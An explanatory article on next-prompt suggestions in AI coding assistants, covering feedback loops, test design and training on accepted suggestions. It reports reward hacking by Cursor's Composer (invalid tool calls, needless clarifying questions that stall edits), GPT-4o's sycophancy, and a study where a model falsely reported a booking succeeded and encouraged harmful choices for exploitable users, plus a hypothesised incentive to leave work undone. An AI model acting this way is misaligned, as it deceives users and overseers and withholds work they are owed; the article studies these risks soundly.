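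Later, users' habits change. Now 42% would ask to see the changes and only 35% would ask for the tests. But the suggester still offers "run the tests", and one in six of the users who would have typed something else accept it, so the log shows 46% for the tests and 35% for the changes. A suggester retrained on this log will keep offering "run the tests", even though more people would now ask to see the changes. This loop depends on suggestions changing what people ask for. If people accepted only what they would have typed anyway, the proportions in the log would stay correct.

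Users' wording also becomes more uniform, as people who would have typed "check it still works" or "tests?" now send "run the tests". Bhat and colleagues cite a related finding from a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, that AI suggestions made people's writing more alike by moving it toward Western styles. A developer can watch for this by measuring how many user messages exactly match something the suggester has offered, including messages that users typed themselves.

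Leaving accepted suggestions out of the training data isn't a complete fix, because the suggester may influence typed messages too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI trained to be biased. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. If suggestions work in the same way, a user who has often seen "run the tests" suggested may type it out of habit on a turn with no suggestion. The cleanest source of training messages is users who have never had suggestions switched on.

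### Checking a new suggester

The invented results below compare a new suggester with the old one and with no suggestions. The provider assigned users to the three groups at random.

| Measure | No suggestions | Old suggester | New suggester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a suggestion | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Accept rate | – | 25% | 35% |
| Acceptances per 100 turns | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| Average length of accepted text | – | 20 characters | 12 characters |
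| Characters accepted per 100 turns | 0 | 400 | 252 |
| Acceptances followed by an undo | – | 4% | 7% |
| Tasks finished | 61% | 63% | 61% |

The accept rate rises by 40% in relative terms, but acceptances per turn hardly change, users save less typing, and more of the accepted messages lead to an undo. Users of the new suggester finish no more tasks than people who see no suggestions. Without the group that sees no suggestions, the provider would know that the new suggester was worse than the old one, but not that it had stopped being useful.

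"Finished" needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the user felt. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), 55 students wrote a program with an AI completion tool, and the researchers counted the task as complete if the program passed all 26 tests. Only 22 students completed it. The researchers also inserted incorrect suggestions to see who would accept them, and recorded how often people modified or deleted what they had accepted. Inserting incorrect suggestions is a good way to find out whether people read before pressing Tab. With next-prompt suggestions, this should be done in a study with disposable files, because an agent may carry out whatever the participant accepts.

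Blind ratings catch faults that counts miss. Raters see a conversation and both models' suggestions in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one that would help more. They should also be able to answer that neither would help. They can judge suggestions that no user has accepted, as well as turns where one model made no suggestion. But raters don't know what the user had in mind, so their ratings should only supplement the live results.

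Someone needs to look at the output as well as the metrics. In one round of testing at GitHub, two candidates passed every numerical check, on benchmarks and with live users, but staff who tried them found that they interrupted too often, duplicated code and put insertions in the wrong place. GitHub turned such failures into 19 test cases and ran every later candidate on them. A survey of people using the final model was less informative. Only 25 of about 200 people replied, all of them knew they were in an experiment, and they had to compare the new suggestions with their memory of earlier weeks. Three noticed an improvement and 22 noticed no difference.

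Automatic judges can't do this job yet. GitHub used a judge to estimate, from records of earlier choices, how users would respond to each candidate's suggestions. Live users tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from candidates with higher ratios of expected acceptances to expected rejections. But in the first phase of the project, the ratio had almost no correlation with the amount of surviving text, and in the second phase the correlation was negative. None of these correlations was statistically reliable, because each phase had at most ten experiments.

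### How many users a test needs

A test has to be large to detect a realistic improvement. For two accept rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of suggestions needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 20% to 21%, the bracket is 0.1600 + 0.1659 = 0.3259 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each group needs about 25,600 suggestions.

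That formula treats every suggestion as independent, but one person's choices resemble each other. If each user sees $m$ suggestions and the correlation between two choices by the same user is $\rho$, the developer must multiply $n$ by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 suggestions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 74,000 suggestions from 3,700 users. Running the test for longer helps little. With 200 suggestions per user, the factor is 20.9 and each group still needs about 2,700 users. However long the test runs, each group needs at least about 2,560 users.

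Heavy users make the problem worse. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, students accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions with a standard deviation of 30.9, so a few people accounted for much of the total. If the number of suggestions per user averages 20 with a standard deviation 1.5 times that, the factor rises from 2.9 to 7.4 and each group needs about 9,500 users. A developer can avoid most of this by calculating each user's accept rate and then averaging over users, though the result describes the typical user rather than the typical suggestion.

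Switching between the two suggesters at random within each user's sessions reduces the number of people needed, because differences between users largely cancel. At 20 suggestions per user, the test would need about 2,300 people in total instead of 7,400. This design works well for comparing the wording of suggestions, but not for measuring steering or finished tasks, because the effects of the two suggesters can't be separated once a user has seen both. Those outcomes need separate groups, which often have to be large. Detecting the difference between 61% and 63% of tasks finished takes about 9,200 independent tasks per group.

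The accept rate is a poor main outcome for comparing suggesters that differ in coverage. If the new suggester shows nothing on the hardest 20% of turns, its accept rate is measured on easier turns than the old one's, and randomly assigning users doesn't correct this. Acceptances per turn, or time saved per turn, keep the comparison fair because they include the turns without a suggestion.

Testing many versions also produces false successes. GitHub ran 20 candidates through full live tests with 12 measures each. At the 5% level, about 12 of those 240 comparisons would look significant even if no candidate had changed anything. The 10% fall in dismissals that GitHub reports for its final model had a p-value of 0.045, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it is not significant after correcting for the 12 measures. The usual precaution is to name one main outcome in advance and repeat the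 test on new users before trusting the size of the gain.

GitHub's tests lasted between 5 and 14 days, which is long enough to detect short suggestions and extra undos. But a feedback loop in the logs appears only after the suggester has been retrained on its own accepted messages, and users' habits may take months to change. To detect these two effects, a provider has to withhold suggestions from some users through several rounds of training and compare their requests with everyone else's.

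## Using the choice to train the assistant itself

A developer who wants to train the assistant on accepted and rejected suggestions has to work out what each choice implies about the assistant's previous answer. If the assistant fixes a bug and the programmer accepts the suggestion "commit this", the fix was probably good, since people don't usually commit work they think is wrong. If the programmer accepts "undo that change" instead, the fix was probably bad, but both choices would be logged as acceptances.

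### What a yes implies about the answer

The figures below are invented for a case where 80% of answers are good and the suggester picks its text without regard to answer quality. In the last row, the program shows "commit this" and "undo that change" equally often and logs only the accept/reject bit.

| Suggestion | Accepted after a good answer | Accepted after a bad answer | Chance the answer was good, if accepted | Chance the answer was good, if rejected |
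|---|---|---|---|---|
| commit this | 40% | 5% | 97% | 72% |
| undo that change | 2% | 50% | 14% | 89% |
| run the tests | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| One of the first two, text unknown | 21% | 27.5% | 75% | 81% |

Without the suggestion's text, an acceptance is slight evidence that the answer was not good. Rewarding every acceptance would therefore train this assistant toward worse answers.

If the developer has the text of each suggestion, they can give it a sign, such as +1 for "commit this", −1 for "undo that change" and 0 for "run the tests". The reward is the sign if the user accepts and 0 otherwise. Ignoring rejections loses little information. Users are 8 times as likely to accept "commit this" after a good answer as after a bad one, and 25 times as likely to accept "undo that change" after a bad answer as after a good one. Rejecting either suggestion changes the odds that the answer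 was good by a factor of two at most, and users never read many of the suggestions they rejected.

A real suggester will offer "undo that change" mostly after answers that look wrong, so the suggestion is evidence against the answer even before the user accepts or rejects it. But that evidence is the suggester's own assessment, so if the same model writes the answers, it is partly grading its own work.

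### Getting the sign right

A few hundred suggestions probably account for a large share of acceptances, so people could set the signs of those suggestions by hand and leave the rest to a language model. If the model gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the signs wrong at random, the average reward is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With 10% wrong, four-fifths of the signal is left, and training needs about 56% more data to make up for it. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because more data doesn't remove them.

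The right sign can also depend on the original request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) train models on users' follow-up messages, splitting each message into parts. A part counts as a needed fix if every fully adequate answer to the original request would already have satisfied it, and as an optional refinement if it only narrows the choice among adequate answers. New requests and parts too vague to use provide no training signal.

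Suppose a user asks the assistant to fix a bug and check that the tests pass, and then accepts the suggestion "run the tests". By this criterion, the acceptance suggests that the assistant skipped a step it was asked to do, so its sign should be −1. If the user asked only for the fix, the same acceptance just continues the work. *UPSHIFT* (2026), on fitting a model to one user's preferences, also allows that a follow-up may advance the task rather than revise it.

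Models have been poor at classifying such messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up in 108 conversations as praise, complaint or neither. Two human annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on only 55% of messages and detected 36% of those that contained feedback. Today's models should do better, but disagreement between people limits how closely any model can match their labels.

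Politeness causes the worst systematic errors. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models shop on a simulated website and trained them each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the user's reaction. In one version, three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the judge mistook warm thanks for approval when customers were giving up and leaving. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. It misclassified 1.0% of these polite departures and of polite complaints, down from 15.8%, and four of its five runs did well for two weeks. Their performance then declined, even though few of the attempts they were trained on were failures, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

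Users don't press Tab to be polite, which is an advantage of using the choice as a training signal. But the suggester wrote the words of an accepted suggestion, so if a user accepts "great, now commit it", the "great" is no evidence that the user was pleased.

Users can also be sincerely wrong. In a second test, Kongsilp's agents handled customer service requests, and the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the job was done. The judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days the larger agent's score fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, so mistaken thanks can't account for the whole fall. All the users were also simulated. But a programmer who accepts "commit this" without running the tests similarly doesn't know whether the work was done correctly.

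### Which part of the answer to change

Suppose the assistant breaks the date parser on its fourth turn, nobody notices until the tenth, and the user then accepts the suggestion "undo the parser change". Penalizing the tenth turn would be a mistake, since it may have exposed the problem. Deciding which earlier turn deserves the reward or penalty is called credit assignment.

Even within one answer, it is hard to tell from the final reward which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this problem in agent runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, barely affects the reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It records the model's probabilities with the hint, then trains the model to produce them without it, for that turn only.

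Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the hint. For each token $y_i$ of an answer to conversation $x$, they calculate

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $o$ is the next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. If a token had a probability of 60% without the message and 6% with it, $A_i$ is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Nobody has to assign a sign. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a sentence, and complains. The complaint counts against the extra words.

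The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 such exchanges from real chats. They used one set of conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, and another picked at random.

| Test | Before | Filtered chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
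| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and most of them disappear with random chats, which are closer to what a provider's log contains. But the method handles changes of subject well. When a user asks for an email and then for the answer to a multiplication problem, the values of $A_i$ are close to zero, so training hardly changes the model.

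An accepted suggestion could replace $o$, but the model would learn less from it than from a typed message. The suggester generated it from the same conversation, so a model that already assigns a high probability to "run the tests" learns little from seeing it.

Training only on whether users praised an answer or complained about it has given mixed results. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers that drew praise and penalized those that drew complaints. One model's score on a set of difficult requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3 when trained on chats from one source, and to 24.3 with chats from another. A second, much weaker model improved slightly with the first source and a lot with the second. Praise was also a doubtful reward. In one dataset, many of the prompts that led to praise came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised the model to encourage it.

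### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live users' reactions, though it doesn't mention using reactions to next-prompt suggestions. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments (Cursor, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor added training on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

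Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. As with Cursor Tab, the short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. The rewards are still so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

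In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or margins of error. If these are relative changes and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied, the new rate would be 9.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 142,000 follow-ups in each group, even if every follow-up were independent.

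Cursor hasn't published the reward, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes, so the first two measures are probably close to what training rewarded. Those measures could improve without users getting more work done, and Composer did learn to score well in ways that didn't help users.

In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward. Suppose Composer fails at a difficult task 70% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Trying the task then gives an average reward of −0.4, while an invalid call brings no reward or penalty. Training therefore makes trying less likely and invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

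The second problem was harder to spot. Composer started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but asking more of them kept raising the reward however few edits were left, so the editing rate would have collapsed if nothing had changed. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it doesn't describe the change.

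In both hacks, the model exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Cursor Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing nothing, which works because a programmer loses very little when no suggestion appears. But when an agent asks an unnecessary question, the user loses a whole turn.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models can't get away with cheating as easily in live training, because real users notice when work isn't done. That is true only if the reward reflects users' annoyance. Here it evidently didn't, or didn't give it enough weight, and Cursor had to look at a separate measure.

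### Thumbs and flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known failure of training on user feedback involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a more deliberate signal than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

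OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy, including one that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

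For example, suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main reward alone. If the extra reward makes up more than about 29% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the main reward hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published how it weights its rewards.

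The usual checks didn't stop the release. Offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and relied on the favourable test results. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when live tests look good.

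Later reporting made the decision look worse. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) compare the company's changes to turning a dial that destabilized some users' minds. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

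The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people do, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Users also trusted flattering models more, so they have a reason to rate flattering answers highly.

Accepted suggestions could have the same bias. If the assistant calls a plan excellent, "let's start" is a natural reply and easy to accept. If it points out a serious flaw, the user has to think, and will probably type a reply that no suggester could have written. Rewarding acceptances would therefore favour the answer that praised the plan, even if nobody gave it a thumbs-up.

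### Training against users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more harmful ways than flattery to influence a rating. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

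In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to use drugs. Some rated the model highly when it encouraged the harmful choice. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encourage the harmful choice, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A model that can tell users apart can treat them differently, so even a small group's ratings can shape how it treats people like them.

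The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying when a second model removed harmful conversations from its training data, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change.

The study used simulated users, some of them designed to be exploitable, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a product. It does show that safety-trained models can learn such behaviour within a few rounds. The effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

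### An incentive to leave work undone

A provider could reward its assistant whenever the user accepts the next suggestion. People accept a suggestion more readily when the next step is obvious, and the assistant's answer largely determines how obvious it is. The assistant could therefore get more reward by ending its answer just before an obvious step.

A user might ask the assistant to "fix the date bug and make sure the tests pass". A complete answer fixes the bug, runs the tests and reports the result. The user's next request is then hard to predict, so they might accept the next suggestion 20% of the time. An incomplete answer fixes the bug and stops, and the user might accept the suggestion "run the tests" 45% of the time. With Cursor's simple reward and $\tau = 0.25$, the average reward is −0.05 for the complete answer and 0.20 for the incomplete one. If the assistant gives each answer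 half the time, subtracting the overall average leaves −0.125 and +0.125, so training teaches it to leave the tests for later.

The assistant can also make the next message easier to predict. It could end each answer with "Shall I run the tests?", so that the user is likely to accept "yes, run them" as a suggestion. The connection is more direct in Qwen Code, which turns an explicit tip in the answer into the suggestion. An assistant trained on acceptances in such a program could write the suggestions it is rewarded for.

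Signed rewards reduce the problem. "Run the tests" would earn −1 here because the user had already asked for them. But an accepted "commit this" still earns +1, so the assistant gains by sounding more confident about a fix than it should. A penalty for extra turns also helps. If the incomplete answer always requires one more turn from the user, any penalty above 0.25 makes the complete answer the better choice.

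No provider seems to have published results from training an assistant on accepted suggestions, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. In the closest case, Cursor's deployed agent Composer put off work by asking clarifying questions because its reward made that safer. Cursor also penalizes Composer for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, which suggests the problem is familiar, although it doesn't report how common the problem was or what caused it.

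Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that training an assistant to predict users doesn't have to cause this. Their assistant uses its predictions to revise each draft before showing it. With simulated users, it reached 79.6% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers encouraged it to ask more questions, its scores fell on every type of task.

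Zeng and colleagues reward the assistant for the finished task, subtract a small amount for the user's effort, and give no reward for accurate predictions. The assistant therefore gains nothing by making the user predictable.

A provider could test the argument by training two copies of an assistant and adding the acceptance reward for only one. It could then compare how many of the requested steps each copy completes before it first stops, how many messages users send per finished task, and how many accepted suggestions ask for something the user had already requested. If acceptances rose over many rounds of training while these measures stayed the same, the argument would be wrong, or the effect it predicts would be too small to matter in practice.

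The provider should check separately how the assistant treats users who accept most suggestions. An assistant that can recognize these users might leave steps undone only for them, which would hardly change the overall averages. Williams and colleagues' model similarly gave its worst advice to only 2% of users.

Stopping early is also sometimes right. Most users would want an assistant to ask before pushing code to a shared repository, even though asking leaves an obvious step undone. A provider that penalized every unfinished step could train the assistant to push without asking.

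### Why a provider might still want the signal

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit ratings. But everyone who sees a suggestion either takes it or doesn't, so that choice can provide feedback from users who never rate anything.

Chang and colleagues also show that behaviour can contain information missing from the text of an answer. They recorded people's mouse movements, and their eye movements by webcam, while they compared two answers. A model that read only the text correctly predicted which answer people preferred 55% of the time, and one that used their behaviour was right 64% of the time. The 64% figure may be somewhat high because the researchers chose the most useful features using the same comparisons they later tested on.

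Accepted suggestions also come from people doing their own work, who, unlike paid labellers, have to live with what they approve. A programmer who accepts "commit this", for example, has a commit in the project. This makes the choice harder to fake, but someone could still write a script that accepts suggestions thousands of times. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model.

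A cautious provider could begin by using the signal to choose which answers to review and leaving it out of the reward, so that training wouldn't encourage the assistant to exploit it. In the invented table at the start of this section, 86% of the answers followed by an accepted "undo that change" were bad, compared with 20% of all answers. Reviewers who started with those answers would find about four times as many failures for the same effort as reviewers who picked answers at random.
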